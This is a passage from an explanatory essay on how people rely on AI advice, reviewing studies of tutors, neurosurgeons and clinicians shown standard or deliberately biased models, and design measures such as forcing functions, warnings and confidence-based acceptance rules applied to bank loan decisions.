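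Expertise didn't solve the problem either. The AI was right 80% of the time, but with its help the tutors' average accuracy was between 70% and 73%, and the others' was between 74% and 77%. The tutors often overrode correct advice. They were also less likely to accept wrong advice, but because the AI was usually right, overriding it lowered their accuracy overall.

### Doctors and biased advice

Medicine is a harder test because doctors have relevant knowledge and strong reasons to be careful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI and 87.7% with the AI's prediction. Adding a saliency map raised their accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

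*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Team accuracy was therefore just the rate at which doctors agreed with the AI, and an explanation that persuaded them to follow all of its advice would have produced a perfect score. An accuracy gain in such an experiment means little, because it doesn't show how explanations affect doctors when the AI is wrong.

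The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised study that included wrong advice. Researchers asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge from written cases and chest X-rays whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' sudden breathing failure. Participants saw some cases with advice from a standard model and others with advice from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw image-based explanations. Participants' accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

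| Model | Change with the answer only | Change with an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations reduced the harm from the biased model by about two points, but the 95% interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the explanations clearly showed that the model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

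This result is relevant to the assumption that people will check the reasons and act on what they find. The clinicians had evidence that the advice was unsound, and it made little or no difference. Perhaps they didn't understand what the highlighted areas meant, in which case a sentence such as "this diagnosis is based on the patient's bones" might have worked better. Jabbour, one of the researchers, wants tools that explain a model's reasons in a way clinicians can understand. The study used written cases, so it doesn't show how the clinicians would treat real patients, whom they could examine and monitor.

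### Making people think before they accept advice

If people don't examine explanations on their own, designers can try to make them do so. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts quick acceptance, for instance by making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, summarised by Vasconcelos and colleagues, such features reduced agreement with both wrong and correct advice. People did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

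Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose a forcing function raises recovery from 20% to 40% but lowers agreement from 95% to 90%.

| AI's accuracy | Team accuracy without forcing | Team accuracy with forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 70% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 85% |

The better the AI, the more a bank loses when officers second-guess correct advice. The extra effort is also a drawback, and a busy officer may find a way around the delay.

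Designers can instead ask people to record their own judgment first. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this in their flat-pricing experiments, the harm from showing people the model's weights disappeared. Fok and Weld describe another approach, in which the AI presents evidence for and against each option without recommending one. A loan officer might see that an applicant has high debts but left a steady job for a better one, and would have to weigh the two. This prevents the officer from simply accepting an answer, but it takes longer and loses the benefit of following a model when it is more accurate than the officer.

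Warnings take less effort to provide than explanations. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues on LSAT questions, in which a permanent reminder not to rely too heavily on the AI tended to make people rely on it more appropriately. Other measures reduced overreliance but slowed people down. People were more accurate with the AI's help than alone, but still slightly less accurate than the AI itself.

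A bank could also stop asking officers to judge every piece of advice. Cohen and colleagues calculated how a simple rule would have performed on their visual puzzles. The rule accepted the AI's answer when its top option was much more probable than the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. Agreement with correct answers would have been 95.0% and recovery 31.2%, giving an accuracy of 69.5%. That is nine percentage points higher than when people saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves.

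The researchers calculated this from answers they had already collected, so nobody has shown that the rule would do as well with new people and puzzles. The rule also works only if the AI's confidence is lower when it is wrong. A bank could test the rule by choosing the cut-off on one set of past loans and measuring accuracy on another. In the EU, any refusal the model made alone would count as a fully automated decision, so the applicant could still ask for a person to review the case.
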